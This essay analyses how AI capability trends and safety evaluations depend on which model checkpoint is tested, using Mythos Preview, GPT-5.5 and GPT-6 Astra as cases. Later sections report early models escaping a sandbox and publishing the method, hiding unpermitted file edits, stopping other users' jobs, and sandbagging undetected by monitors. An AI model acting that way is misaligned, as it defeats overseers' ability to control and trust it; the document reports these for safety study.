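On June 11, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and listed the two versions separately. It called one "early" and the other "April", after the month partners received it. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5), and the early version was very close to it.

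These labels are easy to confuse because Epoch AI's "April" version is the stronger one, while AISI's April report covers the weaker one. Matching them by month would credit the partners' version with 3 completions instead of 6. AISI describes its second checkpoint only as "newer", and Epoch AI identifies that checkpoint as the partners' version.

### How the two versions produced opposite verdicts

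| Measurement | Version of Mythos Preview | Result | What a reader might conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, tested in March | Early | At least 16 hours, against 12 for Opus 4.6 | Some progress, of unknown size |
| AISI's "The Last Ones", April report | Early | 3 of 10, the same as GPT-5.5 | No better than GPT-5.5 |
| AISI's "The Last Ones", May report | Newer | 6 of 10, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 | Clearly better than GPT-5.5 |
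| Epoch AI's hacking index, June | April | 7 months ahead of trend, against 3 for GPT-5.5 | A large jump |

The second and third rows led to much of the public argument. Sceptics who said that Mythos Preview was on a par with GPT-5.5 were often citing tests of the early version. They were right about that version, but they mistakenly applied the result to the model Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

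None of the individual comparisons is strong. The significance test on these attack simulations showed that the difference between 3 and 6 completions could easily be due to chance, and the intervals of 3 to 13 and 1 to 5 months overlap. The overlap makes the evidence look weaker than it is, though, because both intervals include uncertainty about the slope of the same trend line, and an error in that slope would move both models in the same direction. Most of the support for a real difference comes from tests with many more tasks than AISI's simulations, including two that measure how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

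The answer also depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws but not in finding new ones, because the tests for finding flaws in source code were too easy for the best models. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the programme, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

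### Measuring the distance from a trend

Time horizons have tended to grow by a constant factor per month, so analysts usually fit a straight line to their logarithm:

log₂(horizon) = a + t/d

Here t is the date in months, a is the starting level and d is the doubling time. Capability indexes that combine many benchmarks have tended to rise by a constant number of points instead, and the analyst can fit a line to the score directly. In either case, a model's lead over the trend is

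months ahead = (model's value − line's value on the same date) / (line's rise per month)

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, based partly on internal tests. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it fitted a line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about 5 months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure of 7 months, which comes from an index of hacking ability rather than general ability.

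### Choosing the version and its date

Mythos Preview has at least four possible dates on a trend line: February 24, when staff began using an early version; March, when METR tested one; April 7, when partners got access; and May 8, when METR published its estimate. The first and last are 73 days apart, which is about half a doubling on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months.

If the delay between first internal use and release were the same for every model, dating them all by first internal use would shift the trend line left without changing its slope. The slope changes when an analyst mixes the two kinds of date or when the delay changes over time. Outsiders seldom know when staff first used a model, so release dates are usually the only ones available for the whole series.

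Each score also has to keep the date of the weights that produced it. Giving the April version the February date would raise its lead on Epoch AI's index from 7 months to about 8.4, but nobody has shown that a model that capable existed in February, and the early version scored much lower. Plotting the early version's score at April 7 would understate the progress Anthropic had made by then.

The best choice depends on what the trend is for. To estimate what attackers or defenders could do with the model, an analyst needs the version that partners received and the date they received it. The date when Anthropic saved each checkpoint would be better for estimating how quickly it improves its models internally, but for Mythos Preview, outsiders know only the latest date each checkpoint could have been saved.

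#### Deciding which models belong on the line

Many trend lines include only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so a frontier line leaves it out and bends upwards at Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so a line through publicly available models would include Opus 4.7 instead and continue almost straight.

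The analyst must also choose where the recent period starts. In its system card, Anthropic fitted its index with the slope changing at different models. With the change at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Only one model comes after the later change, so the higher figure is mostly the size of that model's jump, expressed as a rate.

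### A doubling time of 24 days

A calculation from an online forum shows what can happen when an analyst estimates a pace from two points. On the day of the announcement, one participant converted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, into time horizons. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview 93.9%. The conversion gave 50% horizons of 6 hours and 34.4 hours, a 5.7-fold increase. Another participant noted that the two releases, on February 5 and April 7, were 61 days apart and worked out the doubling time:

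61 / log₂(5.7) = 61 / 2.51 = 24 days

The usual estimates at the time were around four months.

Dating Mythos Preview from February 24, when Anthropic was already using it, would wrongly shrink the gap to 19 days and the doubling time to about 8 days. It would date one model by internal use and the other by release, although Anthropic's staff presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release too. If they had Opus 4.6 for the same six weeks, the gap is still 61 days. The earlier date would also give the finished model's score to a checkpoint from six weeks earlier.

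METR's estimates give a very different result for the same two models.

| Growth in 50% horizon | Both models dated by release (61 days) | Only the newer dated by internal use (19 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7-fold (forum conversion) | 24 days | 8 days |
| 1.3-fold (METR, 12 to 16 hours) | 147 days | 46 days |

The METR row needs two corrections that would both shorten the doubling time, though outsiders can't make either precisely. The 16 hours is a lower bound, so the true growth could be larger. METR also tested the early version, which existed by March, so 61 days is too long a gap for that score.

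METR's estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with almost any growth rate. If Opus 4.6 is placed at 12 hours, the top of the Mythos Preview interval (55 hours) gives a doubling time of 28 days, and the bottom (8.5 hours) gives no growth. The interval for Opus 4.6 is also wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours at 95% confidence, which contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a set of tasks that the best models had nearly exhausted.

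The forum conversion has a similar problem, as the person who made it warned. Some problems on SWE-bench Verified have faulty tests, which lower the highest possible score below 100% by an unknown amount. As a rough check, we can assume that the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the log-odds of the score. With a ceiling of 100%, moving from 80.8% to 93.9% adds 1.30 to the log-odds. With a ceiling of 95%, the same scores add 2.71, and the 5.7-fold jump in the horizon becomes about 38-fold. The conversion can't establish a pace if a few faulty problems can change its result this much.

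### How far one model moves the slope

Fitting a line through many models reduces each model's influence but doesn't remove it. AISI publishes an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9.

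AISI checked the second estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on any single model. The check doesn't test the choice of starting date or tasks, and it covers only the models before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which were far above the line.

A model's influence on the slope depends on its position. If a model is r doublings above the line on date x, a least-squares fit (the standard way to draw a line through scattered points) changes the slope by

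r × (x − average date) / (sum of squared distances of all dates from the average)

A model affects the slope most when it falls at either end of the period and has almost no effect near the middle. The newest model is always at the end, and testers know its value least precisely.

Suppose six models came out three months apart, and their horizons doubled every 4.7 months. The table shows the doubling time an analyst would get if the last model had a longer horizon than the line predicts and the analyst then dated that model six weeks earlier, at its first internal use.

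| Last model's horizon | Dated by release | Dated six weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| As the line predicts | 4.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Twice the prediction | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |
| Four times the prediction | 3.2 months | 3.1 months |

In this example, the choice of version affects the doubling time more than the date does. If the early checkpoint were at twice the prediction and the later one at four times, the choice between them would change the doubling time by 0.6 months, while the six-week difference in dates changes it by 0.3 months at most. In the two-point forum estimate, by contrast, the date alone changed the answer by a factor of three. If the model at twice the prediction had been the third of the six instead of the last, the doubling time would have been 4.9 months rather than 3.8.

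Adding Mythos Preview changes the trend in METR's data only slightly, as would be expected in a longer series. AISI calculated an 80% doubling time from those data of 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 months with it. The small change is reassuring about the trend, but it reflects only the early version, because METR's list has no entry for the version that partners received.

### A single jump or a faster trend

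AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. This was reasonable because the two look the same until later models arrive. Later models would follow a higher line parallel to the old one if the jump was isolated, but would keep moving further from the old line if the trend was faster.

Telling them apart could take most of a year. If the old doubling time is 4.7 months and the new one is 3 months, the distance from the old line grows by 0.6 doublings in five months and 1.2 in ten. METR says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2, or one doubling, in each direction. A difference of 0.6 doublings would therefore be hard to see in one model's estimate, although several models drifting the same way would be more convincing.

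By June, the evidence leaned towards a single jump. Opus 4.7 was almost on Anthropic's old trend line, though this is weak evidence because it came out nine days after Mythos Preview and may be a smaller kind of model. Claude Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, was only modestly better at hacking. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. The more recent results, described below, point the other way.

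### Token caps

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons. This limit makes new models comparable with old ones, which had the same budget, but makes every estimate too low. On its attack simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit.

Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed cap hides more of their ability. The capped trend therefore probably understates how fast the best achievable performance is rising. AISI could not fix this by removing the cap, because success rates would then be too high to calculate a horizon.

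As with Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores, two checkpoints belong on the same trend line only if testers gave them the same token budget. For its published puzzle results, AISI used a budget of 2.5 million tokens on the easier levels and 50 million on the harder ones. On the easier levels, it also cut the number of runs per task from 10 to 5 for newer models, which makes the average score noisier but does not bias it.

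### Saturated tests

Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum, so the two models looked about equal. The difference appeared when researchers released two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which neither model was near the maximum. Epoch AI also had to estimate the real maximum for some tests. In ExploitGym, it counted only about 584 of the 898 flaws as fully exploitable, though it found that its results did not depend on the exact number.

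Saturation is worse for time horizons, because the horizon comes from the task length at which a model starts to fail. METR assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the model would solve 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

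If a model solves every long task, the data put no upper limit on h. Suppose a model solves all six tasks in a test, each 12 hours long. With β at 1, this would happen 28% of the time if the model's horizon were 50 hours and 87% of the time if it were 500 hours, so the result rules out neither.

This is close to AISI's situation. It has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI can therefore tell that both models are above the old trend but has little idea how far.

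When the data stop limiting the estimate, the analyst's choices fill the gap. METR tried several changes on Opus 4.6, then the model with its longest measured horizon:

- Leaving out the tasks that are public lowered the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks.
- Using other reasonable curves instead of the formula above changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.
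- Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered it from 12 hours to 9. The altered record is better than the real one, but without the odd failures on easy tasks the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.
- Treating all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

The first change alone would make the step from Opus 4.6 to a 16-hour Mythos Preview 2.2-fold instead of 1.3-fold, if the newer model's estimate stayed the same. That estimate would probably change too, since Mythos Preview may also have done better on the public tasks. Like METR's correction in March, such a change has to apply to every model on the line.

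Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability, even if the horizons are measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model's horizon to grow from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series whose ability improves at a constant rate will seem to accelerate as it crosses this range and then slow down.

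That could matter for AISI's trend, because AISI uses the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, part of the change from an 8-month to a 4.7-month doubling time could come from models crossing it. Fithian studied METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering, so AISI's tasks would need to be checked separately.

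### Measurements since the summer of 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR examined the pace of progress at Anthropic with access to results from the company's unreleased models, and it published its report on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

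The choice of versions again affects the result. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 instead of 1.9, and METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models it included. According to thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still describe the record as one step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that description hard to defend.

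Unreleased models need the same dating rule as released ones. Suppose progress is steady, and an analyst dates older models by release but dates a new one today, three months before its release. A 12-month period would then contain 15 months of progress, which would look like a 1.25-fold acceleration. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is a factor of 1.12, so the dating rule could affect how much the unreleased models add, but it could not account for a doubling of the pace.

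Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate is still the best available evidence that the pace changed after Mythos Preview, because METR saw models that outsiders could not.

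METR has also dealt with part of the saturation problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's latest measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on the new set of tasks should not go on the same trend line as the early Mythos Preview's 16 hours unless METR has re-estimated the older models on the new set too.

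AISI's latest result also comes from a new test. On December 1, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

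The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking", with no evidence that it will slow down. AISI also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not publish a new doubling time with the results. A test that one generation always passes and another always fails can't provide one, because it shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between the two.

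Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the new models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. That is likely, but the two results come from different simulations, and AISI had not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. The baseline is also the April result from the early checkpoint, which completed its simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The advance would be smaller if measured from the newer checkpoint, which AISI reported on in May.

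## Judging a finished model from tests of an earlier version

Analysts can redraw a trend line once the finished model is available, but developers have to make some safety decisions during training. They may base those decisions on a version that most users will never see.

### Why developers test before training ends

Some tests take too long to leave until the model is finished. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran uplift trials and expert red-teaming on an earlier snapshot because both needed more time than automated tests. Uplift trials measure how much better people do on a dangerous task, such as planning how to produce a virus, when they have the model's help. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities.

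Staff also use models before customers do. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before partners got the model, so tests of the final version would have come too late to protect the company's own systems. OpenAI changed its rules after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

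Only early testing can work for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at High, the lower of its two danger levels. At the Critical level, a model needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable ones. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI decided during development that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking, then encrypted the model's checkpoints and paused work that did not meet the new controls.

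An early result can speak for the release if four things hold:

- The release descends from the tested checkpoint. OpenAI's o3 failed this condition, because the released model was not a later stage of the one ARC Prize had tested.
- Later training adds little to the skill in question, or the developer allows for the gain.
- The testers gave the model at least the tools, tokens and attempts that users will have.
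- Later training leaves the tested behaviour alone, or the developer tests that behaviour again.

Developers can check the second condition by running quick automated tests on both versions. If the scores are similar, they apply the slow test's result to the finished model. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview and concluded that the earlier snapshot's dangerous capabilities were comparable to the released model's. The method works only if the automated tests are hard enough to show a difference, and Anthropic also reports that the model saturated many of its most concrete evaluations. Two versions that both score near the maximum could still perform quite differently in an open-ended trial.

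### Which version each score comes from

Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and bases its final judgment on the release candidates and on trends during training, but its published results come from different versions depending on the test. Outside testers such as SecureBio, which measures biological risks from AI, reveal part of OpenAI's practice. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI checkpoint.

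| Model and test | Version tested | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, automated biology tests | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Highest score on each test |
| Mythos Preview, uplift trials and expert red-teaming | Helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot | That version's result |
| Mythos Preview, outside tests of hacking and AI research | Early snapshot | That version's result, labelled a lower bound |
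| Claude Sonnet 5, automated biology tests | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Highest score on each test |
| GPT-6 Astra, harmful requests | Model without the filters used in the product | That version's result |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's biology tests | Variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards | Each variant's result separately |

Reporting the highest score from several snapshots is the cautious choice when assessing whether a model could be dangerous. Luck inflates the best of several scores. If five equally good snapshots each solve about 66% of 200 questions, with independent luck, the highest score will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. This gives a danger assessment a small hidden safety margin, but it would mislead someone measuring progress. The highest scores on two tests may also come from different snapshots, so the published results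 can describe a combination of skills that no single version had.

A score just below a threshold should count for little, as Sonnet 5's results show. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on one of them, compared with 0.82 for the earlier Opus 4.7. A public database had limited how often the model could query it, which affected a few subtasks. Anthropic did not interpret the result as a real loss of ability and applied the same protections as for its recent stronger models. It had run only automated tests because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier.

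Scores from one developer's reports over time are not always directly comparable. OpenAI notes that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the values published at launch. Comparing scores within one system card's table is therefore fairer than comparing scores across cards. Published scores can also change after release, as when OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the tests.

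Comparing models from different developers is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. If one company reports the highest score from several snapshots and another reports the score of its released model, part of the gap comes from how they chose which score to report.

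### Errors in both directions

SecureBio's report shows how quickly a model's behaviour can change while its skill stays the same. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model came out on November 17.

One test asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the product's filters off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests, although earlier pre-release checkpoints, such as GPT-6 Astra's, had refused all of them. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused 100%. Scores on a virology test, which leave out refused questions, were about 59% to 62% for all four variants.

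The first variant was a good guide to the released model's knowledge of virology, but it refused requests far less often than the release did. The rise in refusals from 2.1% to 100% had a smaller practical effect than those figures suggest, because variants with the full product safeguards refused every request throughout. The model's own refusals matter when someone gets around the filters or has permission to use the model without them.

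#### Misbehaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview

The most serious published example involves early versions of Mythos Preview acting against their instructions. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs.

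Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all, including all of the most severe, involved versions that predated some of its most effective training against such behaviour. Anthropic found no clear case of the final version hiding what it had done, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Judging the final version by the earlier versions' conduct would therefore overstate how often the final version misbehaves.

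For hacking skill, the error was in the opposite direction, with the early test understating the model's ability. Anthropic's system card, published on the day partners got access, reported that an early snapshot failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems within its token limit. This was probably the "Cooling Tower" simulation, which the newer checkpoint later completed. The card accurately labels the outside results as lower bounds, but it also treats the failure as a limit on how much the model had improved.

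Risk depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much damage each incident does. Anthropic compares the finished model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because clients follow the expert up harder climbs. Suppose the finished model misbehaves half as often as the early version, but each incident does three times as much damage because the model is more skilled and has more access. Its expected harm is then 1.5 times that of the early version.

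#### What the 24-hour review missed

Early tests can also be wrong about the version they examine. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld it from most staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

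Anthropic gives several reasons its tests could miss failures. The automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, the 24-hour limit led the team to look for the most blatant failures, and few people had access. Rare behaviour is also hard to find without a large number of transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of exactly one in a million, 100,000 ordinary transcripts would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, and reaching a 95% chance would require about 3 million. Testers can improve the odds by designing situations to elicit the behaviour, but then they no longer measure the rate in ordinary use.

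Finding no cover-ups in the final version shows that the rate has fallen below one in a million only if Anthropic checked several million of that version's transcripts. Anthropic changed the training specifically to reduce such behaviour, so improvement is likely, but the absence of cases is weak evidence by itself.

### When developers have to test again

Early safety frameworks called for new tests as effective compute grew, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, also limited the time between tests.

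| Framework | When to test or reassess |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, draft of December 2023 | After every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
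| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | During development and before deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3, since February 2026 | A published risk analysis when a released model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |

The later rules rely more on judgment. Part of the reason, OpenAI notes in version 2, is that reasoning methods can unlock new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI therefore planned automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, plus occasional deeper ones. A compute rule would probably have missed the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, since the second came only weeks after the first and the rule would have required a test only after a several-fold increase in computation. But a developer can more easily avoid a rule that depends on its own judgment of whether a model is "significantly" better.

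#### Thresholds below the level of concern

Any rule that allows a gap between tests needs a threshold low enough to flag a model before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold in its framework and sets it to warn that a model may reach a critical ability before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's earlier system cards used "rule-out" tests in a similar way. A model that failed these tasks could not do more demanding AI research, so a model would pass them well before it became dangerous. The tests can rule out danger only while models still fail them. Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 52, when a factor of 4 was enough to match four to eight hours of skilled human work. It also passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer showed that models were below the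 danger level. It relied mainly on staff experience of using the model instead, and said it was less confident in its conclusion about the model than it had been for any previous model.

The threshold can also change between an early test and a late one. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for new biological weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people such as a moderately funded expert team. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the threshold in version 3.3 is the ability to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification that would not have changed its past decisions. But it had acknowledged in April that, on a very literal reading of the old wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help. Someone comparing verdicts on two versions of a model should check which wording each verdict used.

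#### Official guidance

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends evaluating models at several checkpoints during and after training and fine-tuning, and again after deployment, because new abilities and risks can appear as a model develops.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most powerful models, it calls for light tests at trigger points during development, which a developer can define by time, computation or stage of training, and for a full risk assessment before release. It also calls for a safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for capabilities that the tests failed to draw out. The code does not specify how large the margin should be, so a developer can meet this requirement with a small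 one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets these legal duties and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, uses the law's compute thresholds. Those thresholds determine which models the rules cover but not when a developer must test again. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if post-training changes a model's abilities. The second duty is more useful for addressing the gap between versions, because late training can change a model in a few weeks.

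### A safety margin worked through

This invented example shows how to set a margin from past models. A developer has decided to add strong safeguards to any model that solves 80% of a biology test. An early checkpoint of its new model solves 66%. Six earlier models, tested at about the same stage and again when finished, gained 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12 percentage points.

The average gain is 8 points, so the forecast for the finished model is 74. The gains have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A forecast for one new model is a little less certain than that, because six models give only a rough idea of the average:

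standard deviation of the forecast = 2.9 × √(1 + 1/6) = 3.1

The threshold is 6 points above the forecast, or 1.9 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of reaching it would be about 3%. But six gains are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and Student's t-distribution, which accounts for this, gives about 6%. If all the models took tests of the same size, the spread of the gains already includes sampling noise, so the noise doesn't need to be added separately.

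The developer can run the calculation backwards to find an early score that should trigger action. To keep the finished model's chance of crossing 80 at 5%, the early score must be no higher than about 66. To keep it at 1%, the limit is about 61, which is 19 points below 80. Of those 19 points, 8 cover the expected gain and 11 cover the uncertainty.

The answer depends heavily on which past models go into the calculation. If a seventh model, trained with a new kind of reinforcement learning, had gained 20 points, the average gain would rise to 9.7 and the standard deviation to 5.3.

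| Past models used | Forecast | Chance of reaching 80 | Early score that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 74 | 6% | 66 |
| Seven, including the gain of 20 | 76 | 24% | 59 |

The developer could reasonably exclude the seventh model as an exception only if it knew that the new model's post-training would resemble that of the other six. A developer with several checkpoints of the new model could also extrapolate that model's learning curve, though this method misses sudden changes.

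The developer should test the finished model even with a 6% chance. The estimate mainly helps decide whether to start building safeguards now. If the safeguards take two months to build and the final test comes a week before release, a 24% chance of needing them is a strong reason to start early.

The method suits skills, which usually grow during training, but works badly for behaviour, because past changes may differ in direction as well as size. Refusals rose from 2.1% to 100% in under two weeks, a change that no useful margin could have covered, so the only safe approach is to repeat the test on the final version.

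### How far to rely on early tests

The main reason to test early is that a developer can still secure the weights, change the training or delay internal use after a warning, while a test of the final weights can only inform the release. Early tests are also less likely to mislead when they find a dangerous skill than when they find none. If an early checkpoint has the skill, the finished model probably has it too, though later refusal training may hide it. A developer can therefore act on that result without waiting.

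Final tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise them as tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. He suspects this explains why some outside biology tests found large improvements and others found almost none, though the differences could also come from the tests themselves. These comparisons are between models, not between checkpoints of one model, but if awareness of testing also grows during a single training run, an early checkpoint may sometimes show a skill more openly than the release does.

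The main argument against early tests is that a reassuring result is much weaker evidence than an alarming one. The early snapshot of Mythos Preview failed an attack that a later checkpoint could complete, so a company that took that failure as a limit would have underestimated the model it was about to share. Outside testers are at a further disadvantage because the developer decides which snapshot they get and when. The Mythos Preview testers had too little time to run many of the AI research experiments.

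Early tests can also cause false alarms. A developer that acted only on tests of the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant might have delayed the release over a problem that OpenAI fixed in about a week. But the early test also led to the fix, so the harm of a false alarm has to be weighed against the value of finding faults while the developer can still correct them.

Automated tests take few enough resources that a developer can repeat them on the final weights every time, whatever the early results were. Uplift trials take too many to repeat every time, so a developer could reasonably repeat them only when the automated tests show a gap between the early and final versions, or when both versions score too close to the maximum for the tests to show a gap.
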